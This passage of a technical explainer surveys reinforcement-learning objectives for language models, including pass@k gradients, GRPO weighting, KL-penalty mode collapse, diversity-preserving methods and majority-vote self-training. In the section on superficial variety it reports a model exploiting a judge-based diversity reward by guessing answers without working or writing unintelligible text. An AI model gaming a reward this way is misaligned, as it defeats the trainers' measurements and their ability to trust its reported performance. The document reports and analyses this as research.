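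To estimate pass@k from $n$ attempts, of which $c$ are correct, it is tempting to put $c/n$ into the formula. For four attempts at a problem with $q = 0.25$, this gives an average of 0.39 for pass@2, but the true value is 0.4375. The unbiased alternative is the share of groups of $k$ that contain at least one correct attempt:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) derives a matching estimator for the gradient. Each correct attempt gets credit $k/n$. Each wrong attempt gets $k/n$ times the probability that $k-1$ attempts chosen at random from the others include a correct one. With one success in four attempts and $k=2$, the success gets 0.5 and each failure gets 1/6. The failures get credit only because they are grouped with the success, which makes the estimate noisy. The paper's experiments therefore subtract the best score each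 group would have had without the attempt, which reduces the failures' credit to 0 and leaves the success at 0.5.

These credits are unbiased but never negative, so their average is above zero, which adds noise. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) show in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that subtracting the average credit of the other attempts to reduce this noise introduces bias, because whether another attempt improves its group can depend on the attempt being credited. They avoid this bias by recomputing the other attempts' credits from groups that exclude the one being credited. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, this cut the variance of the gradient by an average of 77.4% compared with Walder and Karkhanis's method. It also raised average pass@256 on five maths benchmarks by 2.4% for that model and 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

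The corrected advantage is the average score of groups that contain the attempt minus the average score of groups that don't. In the example with one success in four, this is 1 for the success and −1/3 for each failure. The method of Orney and colleagues gives 0.5 and −1/6. Its advantages are always the corrected ones multiplied by $1-k/n$, because the average over all groups is a weighted mix of the groups with the attempt and the groups without it. The two estimators therefore give the same update up to the learning rate.

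Max@k extends pass@k to rewards other than 0 and 1 by taking the expected highest reward among $k$ samples. If three samples score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the highest scores in the three possible pairs are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimate of max@2 is their average, 0.77. Unlike pass@k, max@k can rank two behaviours on a single prompt differently from their average reward. A cautious approach that always scores 0.6 has a higher average than a risky one that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, but with two attempts the risky approach has the higher expected best score, 0.75 compared with 0.6.

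Walder and Karkhanis trained two language models for different values of $k$ and tested them on a benchmark of competition maths problems. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Trained for | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | $k=1$ | 22.2 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | $k=8$ | 20.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $k=1$ | 51.2 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $k=8$ | 48.6 | 59.0 |

Training for eight attempts raised pass@8 by 3.6 to 5.5 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Walder and Karkhanis report that changing $k$ gradually during training can improve both. No choice of $k$ helps when every attempt fails. At $q = 0.001$, a group of eight contains a success only 0.8% of the time, and the other groups give no information about how to solve the problem.

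### What GRPO's normalisation does

The pass@k factor is one example of a more general way to read these algorithms. If an algorithm multiplies $\nabla q$ by some weight $w(q)$, it is climbing the function whose derivative is $w$. For a large group of right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is close to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so its weight is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \frac{d}{dq}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{q},$$

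which is where the effective objective mentioned earlier comes from. The derivation ignores GRPO's KL penalty and its limit on the size of updates.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret a common adjustment to GRPO in the same way. The adjustment multiplies GRPO's updates by $1-q$ to favour hard problems, which changes the effective objective to $\arcsin\sqrt q + \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The second term is largest at $q = 0.5$, so it mildly rewards leaving some probability on wrong answers. The table gives the weight on $\nabla q$ under each method.

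| Success rate $q$ | Expected reward | GRPO | GRPO times $1-q$ | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 9.95 | 7.46 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0.0000008 |

GRPO gives equal weight to a problem the model solves 90% of the time and one it solves 10% of the time, whereas pass@8 gives almost no weight to the easier problem. The actual updates vary less than the weights in the table, because $\nabla q$ shrinks as $q$ approaches 0 or 1.

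Small groups also limit GRPO's weights. A group of eight with both successes and failures has a success share between 1/8 and 7/8, so its standard deviation is at least 0.33 and its weight is at most about 3. A problem with $q = 0.01$ therefore gets a weight of roughly 3 instead of 10. This is the plug-in error again, because GRPO uses the group's success share in place of the model's success rate.

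### Objectives on the states a policy visits

For an agent that acts over many steps, the occupancy measure is the expected number of visits to each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\lambda^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $\sum_{s,a}\lambda^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. With a general utility, the objective can be any function $F(\lambda^\pi)$. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of spreading visits evenly over all states, imitating an expert's pattern of visits, and keeping a total cost below a limit.

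The Bellman equation, which many standard algorithms use to calculate a state's value from its immediate reward and the value of the next state, does not apply to such objectives. For example, if the goal is to cover a building evenly, the benefit of entering a room depends on how often the policy goes there overall, so the room can't be assigned a value on its own.

The policy gradient survives because of the chain rule:

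$$\nabla F(\lambda^\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\lambda(s,a)}\,\nabla\lambda^\pi(s,a).$$

The sum is the ordinary policy gradient with the derivative of $F$ as a temporary reward. Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, recompute this reward after each step. Suppose a robot divides its time between three rooms in shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the objective is the entropy of those shares. The derivative for a room with share $\lambda$ is $-\ln\lambda - 1$, so the temporary rewards are −0.64, 0.61 and 1.30. The rewards would be equal if the robot spent equal time in each room.

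The temporary reward depends on the occupancy measure, which the trainer has to estimate, for example by counting visits. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) proposes using the same trajectories to estimate both the reward and its long-run total. This requires less data, but a run that enters a rare room makes the room look less rare, which lowers the run's reward. Barakat and colleagues calculate the reward from earlier rounds, which keeps the two estimates independent.

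Counting fails when there are too many states. If a robot's state is a camera image, it may never see the same image twice, so the counts contain almost no information. In *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) instead fit a model of the state distribution, such as a neural network, to the sampled states by maximum likelihood. The statistical error of this estimate depends on the size of the fitted model, not on the number of states. But if the model is too simple to represent the true distribution, some error remains even with unlimited data.

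Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating the distribution when $F$ is concave. A concave function can be written as a minimum over linear functions, so their algorithm searches for the temporary reward by solving a minimisation problem. For each candidate reward, the algorithm needs only the average total reward of sampled trajectories, which is much easier to estimate than a distribution over a huge number of states.

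All of these methods optimise the utility of average behaviour, which can differ from the average utility of single runs. For example, a robot might toss a coin at the start of each run and then stay in one of two rooms throughout. Averaged over many runs, its time is evenly split between the rooms, and the entropy is 0.69. In each run, it visits only one room, and the entropy is 0. A robot that alternates between the rooms gets 0.69 on both measures.

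With a linear objective, scoring the average behaviour gives the same result as averaging the scores of finite sets of runs. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, with a nonlinear objective, optimising average behaviour can give a worse policy for a finite number of runs, and it bounds the resulting error. When a robot has to map a building in one visit, its best next move depends on which rooms it has already seen, so its policy needs a memory. Set-level rewards for language models avoid the mismatch between average behaviour and finite runs because they score the finite groups of outputs that the model produces.

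### When the response is unknown

A bank can't calculate its customers' reactions from its own model. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the gradient of the performative risk into two terms:

$$\nabla\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)\big]}_{\text{loss term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\big]}_{\text{response term}}.$$

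Here $p_\theta$ is the density of the data that result from deploying $\theta$. At the stable coin predictor, the loss term is 0 and the response term is −0.1. The loss term is easy to estimate by averaging the loss gradient over current data. The response term has the same form as REINFORCE, but it is harder to estimate because the bank doesn't know $p_\theta$, whereas a language model can compute its own probabilities.

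Izzo and colleagues assume the bank knows the general form of the distribution, such as a normal distribution with an unknown mean. They estimate the distribution's parameters after each deployment and use the differences between past deployments to estimate how the parameters change with the model. With the coin, the chance of heads when $X=1$ is 0.74 under $\theta = 0.20$ and 0.75 under $\theta = 0.25$. The slope is $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$, which equals the coin's $\varepsilon$ and gives the correct response term.

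Such a small difference is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Estimating that slope with a standard error of 10% requires about 380,000 flips with $X=1$ under each model, while comparing $\theta = 0$ with $\theta = 0.25$ requires only about 16,000. The wider gap doesn't bias the slope estimate here because the coin's response is exactly linear. If the response were curved, the slope across a wide gap could differ from the slope at the current model. The method also needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters.

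*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) keeps the known form but measures the slopes by raising and lowering each parameter slightly. This takes $2d+1$ batches of data for $d$ parameters. Another version updates the slope for one parameter at a time, so after the start it needs only one or three batches per step.

A trainer can also learn how the data depend on the model before optimising the model. The two-stage method in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) assumes that every data point shifts in proportion to the model's parameters. The trainer first deploys a range of models and estimates the shift by regression. After collecting more data under a model with all parameters set to zero, the trainer can simulate any other model's data by adding that model's estimated shift.

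*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) extends this approach to other families of responses and separates two sources of error. Statistical error shrinks with more data, but misspecification error, which comes from choosing the wrong family, does not. Suppose half of a bank's applicants raise some feature by $\theta$ and the other half lower it by $\theta$. A model with one common shift would estimate a shift of zero and miss that the data have become more spread out. Still, the paper concludes that a wrong model can lead to lower risk than methods with no model, because those methods can need far more data.

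**Using only observed losses.** Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that makes no attempt to model the response. It deploys $\theta + \delta u$, where $u$ is a random direction of length 1, observes one loss, and estimates the gradient as

$$\frac{d}{\delta}\,\ell(z;\theta+\delta u)\,u.$$

On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed risk, which assigns each model the average risk of all models within a distance $\delta$ of it. For the coin at $\theta = 0.25$ with $\delta = 0.05$, the method deploys either 0.30, with an average loss of 0.184, or 0.20, with an average loss of 0.194. The corresponding estimates, 3.68 and −3.88, average to the correct gradient of −0.1, but each is almost 40 times as large in magnitude.

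Deploying both models and dividing the difference in their losses by $2\delta$ removes most of this noise. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a two-point estimate for an environment whose transitions and rewards both depend on the policy. A small $\delta$ reduces bias, but the errors in evaluating each policy are also divided by $2\delta$, so they must be much smaller than $\delta$.

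The trainer usually knows the loss function, but neither estimate uses this knowledge. Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, calculate the loss term directly and use extra deployments only for the response term. For the coin, they would score the same predictor, $\theta = 0.25$, on data from two deployments. Its loss is 0.1875 on its own data and 0.1825 on data from $\theta = 0.30$, a change of −0.005 over a distance of 0.05, which again gives −0.1. Their method then takes a step of limited length, deploys the new model, and keeps it only if the risk falls by about as much as predicted. It raises the limit on step length when its predictions are accurate and lowers it when they are not.

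| Method | What it assumes about the response | What the trainer deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | All data shift in proportion to the parameters | A range of models, then the zero model |
| Plug-in | A chosen family contains the true response, at least approximately | A range of models before optimising |
| Slopes from past deployments | The form of the distribution is known and its parameters change smoothly | One new model per step |
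| Known loss with measured response | The risk changes smoothly | $d+2$ models per step |
| One-point | The risk changes smoothly | One randomly shifted model per step |

The methods without a response model also have weaker guarantees. They search for a point where the full gradient is close to zero, which may be only a local optimum, whereas the two-stage and plug-in methods search for the best model overall.

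Du and colleagues compared several of these methods on credit-scoring and income data with simulated responses, giving each method the same number of samples. When everyone responded in the same linear way, the two-stage method and the method of Izzo and colleagues reached smaller gradients than Du's method. When two groups responded in opposite directions, or nonlinearly, Du's method did best on both datasets. With opposite groups, the two-stage method ended with a larger gradient than it started with. The opposite and nonlinear responses were designed to violate the other methods' assumptions, so the results don't show how often real populations violate them.

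Making fewer assumptions requires more deployments. A model with 100 parameters needs 102 deployments per step, and Du and colleagues note that a trial model affects real people even if the trainer later rejects it. They suggest that fewer deployments could be enough if people respond to only a few features of the model.

Errors in the estimates can also carry over from one deployment to the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, study this for plain retraining, where a sampling error changes the deployed model and so the next dataset. Suppose each refit of a coin with $\varepsilon = 0.8$ adds an independent error of standard deviation $s$. After many rounds, the total error has a standard deviation of about $1.67s$, so a 95% confidence interval that counts only the latest error would contain the stable point about 76% of the time. To correct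 such intervals, Gao and colleagues estimate how sensitive the data's log density is to the model, which is also the unknown quantity in the response term.

All of these calculations assume that people react fully before the trainer collects the data. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) drop that assumption and let the data depend on both the current model and the population's previous state. If only half of the coin's response had appeared when the trainer compared $\theta = 0.20$ with $\theta = 0.25$, the estimated slope would be 0.1 and the response term −0.05, half its true size. More flips under the same two models would reduce the noise in these estimates but not the bias.

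## Can a training objective keep a language model's answers diverse?

A language model often gives a narrower range of answers after reinforcement learning than before it. One cause is that updates can favour answers the model already gives more often, as they favour 5 over 7 in the earlier prime-number example. If training follows the exact average update in very small steps, then by the time the model is 99% accurate, it answers 5 about 90% of the time and 7 about 9% of the time. The two answers are equally good, but the model now gives 5 about ten times as often as 7, up from three times as often at the start, and further training increases this ratio.

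Some update rules avoid this. If each update multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of its reward and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, equally good answers keep the same odds relative to each other. But small differences in reward compound, so a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by about 148 after 500 updates. Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse follows from maximising expected reward itself, and that poor exploration and weak regularisation are only part of the explanation. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, points to the update rule as a possible cause and discusses an alternative that gives each action a finite amount of reinforcement. The two explanations are compatible, because the objective determines which policies are optimal and the update rule determines which of them training reaches.

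### The target behind a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model. To derive the optimum stated earlier, write it as a target distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\,[\ln\pi^*(y) - \ln\pi_0(y) + \ln Z]$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

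$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between the policy and the target, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The target is therefore the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to treat penalised reward training as distribution matching.

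The constant $Z$ disappears when we compare two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer nine times as often as another, and both receive a reward of 1. The optimal policy keeps the 9 to 1 ratio at every value of $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't make the split between the two correct answers more even.

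When rewards differ, a smaller $\beta$ favours the better answer more strongly. At $\beta = 0.01$, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At $\beta = 0.001$, the factor is about $2.7\times10^{43}$. In the 9 to 1 case with $\beta = 0.01$, the rarer answer becomes as likely as the other if its reward is higher by $0.01\ln 9$, or about 0.022. If its reward is 0.05 higher, it becomes about 16 times as likely. Both answers therefore stay common only if the reward gap is close to 0.022.

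### Is collapse built into the objective?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue from this formula that common training settings have narrow optima. They count a distribution as diverse if all the high-reward answers have high probability. With a small $\beta$ and varied rewards, the optimum fails this test because slight differences in reward become large differences in probability. With equal rewards, it fails whenever the reference model strongly prefers one correct answer. More compute or a better optimiser would only bring the model closer to the narrow optimum.

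*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents collapse onto one or a few answers. Its argument is that $e^{r/\beta}$ is always positive, so the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can give.

The two papers disagree about what counts as collapse. An answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ is still possible, but nobody will ever sample it. GX-Chen and colleagues' definition is the useful one for someone who draws ten or a hundred answers. Their title is too strong for some cases, though. If the reference model spreads its probability evenly over 50 correct proofs and a checker rewards them equally, the optimum under a KL penalty keeps all 50 equally likely. Without the penalty, a model that produced only one of the proofs would score just as well, which is the failure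 Korbak and colleagues described. A KL penalty can preserve variety among equally good answers only if the reference model already has it.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several values of $\beta$, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. Most of them settled on 1, which the reference model already gave more probability to. When two answers have equal reward, the target keeps the reference model's more probable answer ahead. This explains a preference for 1 but not the runs that settled on 2, so the updates must also have contributed.

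Their remedy, MARA, raises the reward of rarer good answers just enough to cancel the reference model's preference. It picks the good answer $z$ that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every good answer $y$ the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\,\big(\ln\pi_0(z) - \ln\pi_0(y)\big).$$

In the 9 to 1 case with $\beta = 0.01$, the rarer answer gets 0.022 of extra reward, which makes the target an even split. On the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs came close to an even split and still learned to produce valid answers.

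The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the policy's answers. The forward KL divergence averages $\ln(\pi_0/\pi)$ over the reference model's answers. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) favours the forward version because the reverse one rules out any answer to which the reference model gives zero probability. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that training often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k, and propose alternatives to the reverse KL divergence.

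GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the common rule that a reverse penalty makes a policy concentrate on one peak of its target, while a forward penalty makes it cover them all. The rule holds when the policy is too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks, but a language model is far more flexible. They derive the optimum under a forward penalty as $\beta\pi_0(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, so equally rewarded answers again keep their original ratio.

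When rewards differ, the forward penalty favours the higher-reward answer less strongly than the reverse penalty does. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely, and their rewards are 1 and 0.9. At $\beta = 0.01$, the forward penalty favours the better answer by about 20 to 1, and the reverse penalty by about 22,000 to 1. But more spread isn't always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse version worked better for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths, probably because the forward version kept entropy too high.

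### Choosing what counts as different

A model that spreads probability evenly over texts gives more of it to ideas that can be written in more ways. If it can write one proof in 1,000 ways and another in ten, the first proof gets 99% of the probability. The effect of an objective meant to keep answers diverse therefore depends on which answers it treats as different.

**Entropy** counts any difference in the text as diversity. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that an entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference, so an answer's optimal probability is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Equally good answers get equal probability, but bad answers get some too. Suppose one answer earns 1 and a million others earn 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the good answer has a probability of about 2%. Halving $\beta$ raises this to 99.8%, but there are far more than a million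 possible bad texts.

Trainers usually measure entropy one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which creates other problems. Hamid and colleagues note that entropy bonuses often vary individual tokens without changing the overall approach. Adding up the tokens' entropy also favours longer answers, because a 400-token answer has twice the total entropy of a 200-token answer with the same entropy per token.

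**Marginal diversity** compares the meanings of whole answers. *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model to convert each answer to a list of numbers, then scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. If $m_i$ is answer $i$'s average similarity to the others, the diversity of a group of answers is the average of $-\ln(1+m_i)$. An answer's credit is the group's diversity minus its diversity without that answer. The trainer adds a multiple of this credit to the answer's ordinary advantage.

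Suppose three of four answers are identical and the fourth is completely different. The group's diversity is −0.38. Removing the unusual answer lowers it to −0.69, so the answer's credit is the difference, +0.31. Removing one of the duplicates raises it to −0.27, so each duplicate gets −0.11. The calculation does not depend on whether answers are correct, so bad outputs can earn credit for being different, a problem discussed in a later section.

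**The polychromic objective** of Hamid and colleagues multiplies a group's average reward by the group's diversity. In Poly-EPO, Orney and colleagues adapt it to language models using the strategy labels described earlier. They measure diversity as the number of distinct strategies divided by the number of answers. A group of four correct answers scores $1\times\tfrac14 = 0.25$ if they share a strategy and 1 if they all use different ones. A group with no correct answers scores 0, however varied its answers are.

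Multiplication also removes the need to choose a weight for the diversity bonus. If a trainer adds a bonus of at most 0.5 to a reward of 0 or 1, a novel but wrong answer can't score above average once the model is right more than half the time. With multiplication, such an answer can still gain credit by appearing in groups with correct answers.

**Uncertainty about the reward** offers a reason for variety instead of a measure of it. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called ROSA. It draws a reward function at random and scores a group of answers by the best one under that function. Suppose half of users want the answer 5 and half want 7, and the model gives each user two answers. If it answers 5 with probability $p$, the chance of satisfying a random user is

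$$\tfrac12\big[1-(1-p)^2\big] + \tfrac12\big[1-p^2\big] = \tfrac12 + p(1-p).$$

Always answering 5 satisfies 50% of users, while an even split satisfies 75%. The formula contains no explicit reward for variety, but it equals half the earlier variety objective plus a constant. The optimal distribution gives no probability to an answer that no user wants.

The paper proves that with equally likely reward functions, each favouring a different answer, any group size of two or more gives an even split. When the reward functions are not equally likely, the best split depends on the group size. If 90% of users want 5 and the rest want 7, the best share of 5s is 90% for groups of two but about 58% for groups of eight, because the first few samples usually satisfy the majority. The trainer also has to supply the distribution of reward functions. A checker that accepts both primes provides only one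 function, under which any mixture of 5 and 7 is optimal.

The paper criticises objectives like the product for sometimes ranking a less accurate policy above a more accurate one. With groups of four answers, a model that is right 40% of the time and never repeats a strategy scores 0.4 on the polychromic objective, while a model that is always right but uses only one strategy scores 0.25. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the trainer is producing a final model or running an exploration stage.

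In **distribution matching**, the trainer chooses what share of the outputs each kind of answer should have, then trains the model towards those shares. Researchers in controllable text generation did this before the current work on reasoning, using a target distribution over whole texts. *Aligning language models with human preferences* compares one such method, DPG, with the KL penalty. Suppose 10% of a model's biographies are about women and the trainer wants 50%. The smallest change, as measured by the KL divergence from the original model, multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by 5 and every other biography by 5/9. The mix of biographies within each group stays the same, so the trainer gets variety only in the chosen attribute.

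Kulkarni and colleagues apply the same principle to the languages in which a model writes its solutions. Besides the squared distance described earlier, they derive rewards from KL divergences, using each language's share of the solutions in a group. The forward KL reward is the target share divided by the current share. If the target is 0.2 for each language and 10 of the 16 solutions in a group are in English, each English solution earns 0.32, while a single Hindi solution earns 3.2. This is the inverse-probability reward with the target share in place of the original reward. It has no finite value for a language with no samples, and the reverse KL reward has no finite value when the model uses a language whose target share is zero.

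*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the target by reward instead of by attribute. Its method, DMPO, gives each sampled response a target share proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the shares favour high rewards. It then trains the model to bring its relative preferences among the responses closer to those shares. To avoid favouring short responses, it measures preference by the average log-probability per token. The model's actual probabilities therefore don't match the target shares exactly. If a 100-token response and a 200-token response both average −0.3 per token, the method treats them as equally likely, but the model is $e^{30}$ times as likely to produce the shorter one.

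**Inverse-probability scaling** makes each outcome's final probability proportional to its reward. Rewards of 1 and 0.9 give a split of about 53% to 47%, which is much more even than under a KL penalty. But mediocre answers can also keep much of the probability. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and 100 others have 0.1 each, the best outcome gets only 9% of the probability. This problem disappears if the checker gives wrong answers zero reward, but the trainer still has to decide whether an outcome is a final answer, a method or a whole text.

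### What the experiments found

The main language model experiments compare these methods with GRPO or close variants of it. Each arrow in the table points from the GRPO result to the new method's result.

| Method | Model and task | pass@1 | pass@k | Diversity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of six maths benchmarks | 47.2% → 52.8% | Not part of this test | A judge model's rating from 1 to 5, higher than for GRPO |
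| SetPO | Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | Higher than GRPO | Higher up to $k=64$, with a growing gap | Problems with at least two different correct solutions, 351 → 415 |
| Poly-EPO | Qwen3-4B-Base, six maths test sets | Plotted without figures | Pulls ahead of GRPO as $k$ grows | Strategies among correct answers, rising instead of falling |

SetPO's results are the clearest evidence that training can increase diversity without reducing accuracy on the first attempt. Countdown asks the model to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, so one problem can have many correct answers. Among problems where the model found at least two correct answers, the average number it found rose from 2.3 to 3.5. SetPO also beat GRPO at two sampling temperatures (settings that control how random the model's choices are), so the improvement isn't limited to a single temperature.

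The gain in pass@1 depends on the baseline. When Li, Zhang and colleagues added the same diversity credit to DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO, the average rose by only 2.1 points, from 51.7% to 53.8%. Part of the 5.6-point gain over GRPO may therefore come from fixing weaknesses that DAPO already fixes in another way. The table also lists a gain of 8.2 points on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, but the scores it gives, 15.4% and 21.6%, differ by 6.2 points.

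DMPO's main test used hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal. On text problems, DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9% for quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and it gained 2.0% on maths. These scores suggest better exploration, but they don't measure how varied the solutions are.

By contrast, training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 in Walder and Karkhanis's experiments. The results may differ because SetPO keeps the ordinary accuracy reward and adds a bonus.

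A comparison over many attempts (large $k$) needs to include the model before training. Suppose an untrained model solves each problem on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves half the problems on 90% of attempts and the other half on 0.1%. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@64 falls from 96% to 53%. The untrained model has the higher pass@$k$ for every $k$ of 14 or more.

Orney and colleagues saw this pattern in their baselines, where the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base began to outperform GRPO by $k=32$. It also outperformed a version of GRPO with an added diversity bonus, which was larger for answers whose strategy was rarer in the group. In a group of eight answers, one with a unique strategy earned the full bonus, and each of seven sharing a strategy earned 2% of it. This bonus resembles inverse-probability scaling, but it is additive and doesn't depend on correctness. Rewarding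 rarity was not enough to preserve coverage in their test. Poly-EPO's coverage improved more with additional attempts.

The paper's introduction reports that Poly-EPO improves pass@k by up to 20%, but it doesn't give the test set, baseline or value of $k$ for that best-case figure. It's also unclear whether the 20% is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. A rise from 50% to 60%, for example, is a 20% relative gain but only 10 percentage points. The paper presents its pass@k results as curves, which support an advantage for Poly-EPO that grows with $k$ but don't establish 20% as a typical improvement.

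SetPO covers more problems than GRPO on Countdown and on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. These comparisons don't show whether it covers at least as many problems as the untrained model.

Pass@k is less reliable on problems with short answers, because a model can guess them. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly gives a 6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. A model that spreads its guesses over a few plausible numbers does much better, even if none of its reasoning is sound. Pass@k is more convincing on formal proofs, or on tasks like Countdown, where the checker verifies the whole expression.

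### When variety is superficial

One measure of diversity can rise while another falls. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA with Qwen3-1.7B on creative requests and measured variety in word sequences, variety in meaning, and the number of functionally distinct answers.

| Model | Word sequences | Meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
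| MARA, reverse KL | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

All three trained models used more varied wording than the original but less varied meanings. Someone who measured only word sequences would conclude that GRPO had increased diversity. MARA with a forward penalty produced the most distinct answers and also had the highest score from a reward model not used in training, 1.60 compared with 1.32 for GRPO. MARA with a reverse penalty produced 0.18 more distinct answers than GRPO, which is less than the standard error of about 0.25 on each figure.

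MARA had the same problem when used to design drug molecules. On one task, the average number of unique high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally different clusters fell from 67 to 59. The drop in clusters is within the noise, but the extra molecules did not widen the range of structures.

Poly-EPO uses a judge model to count strategies, so the counts depend on how the judge classifies responses. Orney and colleagues instruct it to ignore wording and arithmetic slips. For an equation with absolute values, splitting into cases and squaring both sides count as different strategies. The model being trained found ways to exploit the reward, such as guessing the answer without any working or writing unintelligible text. The researchers had the judge put such responses in a separate category that adds nothing to diversity. This blocks the exploits they knew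 about, but they acknowledge that others may still work.

In the maths experiments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct both judged diversity for the training reward and counted the strategies afterwards, so a model that had learned to exploit this judge would also look diverse in the evaluation. Other results don't depend on the judge. Poly-EPO's answers to the same problem diverged earlier in the text than GRPO's, and its most common final answer received a smaller share of the votes. Majority voting was still at least as accurate as with GRPO, which would be unlikely if the extra variety were only noise.

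Another test of Poly-EPO defined a strategy more loosely. The model had to find a pair of numbers satisfying an equation such as $y = x^2+3x+7$, and every different pair counted as a different strategy. Substituting 1 and then 2 for $x$ gives (1, 11) and (2, 17), which count as two strategies although the method is identical. Across this task and a multiplication task, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. On the equation task, the extra strategies could be little more than different values of $x$.

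## What happens when the model's own majority answer is the reward?

Most of the methods in the previous section needed a checker that could tell right answers from wrong ones. Many questions have no checker, and one way to train on them anyway is to let the model's own samples vote. The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which can train a model on the test questions themselves without seeing their answers. Each step works as follows:

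1. The model writes a group of solutions to a question, for example 16.
2. The trainer extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each solution earns 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. An ordinary algorithm such as GRPO raises the probability of the solutions that beat the group's average.

The label therefore comes from the policy and can change whenever the policy does. The agreement reward described earlier, which gives each answer a reward equal to its probability under the policy, is a smoother version of the same idea and is easier to calculate with.

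### One question at a time

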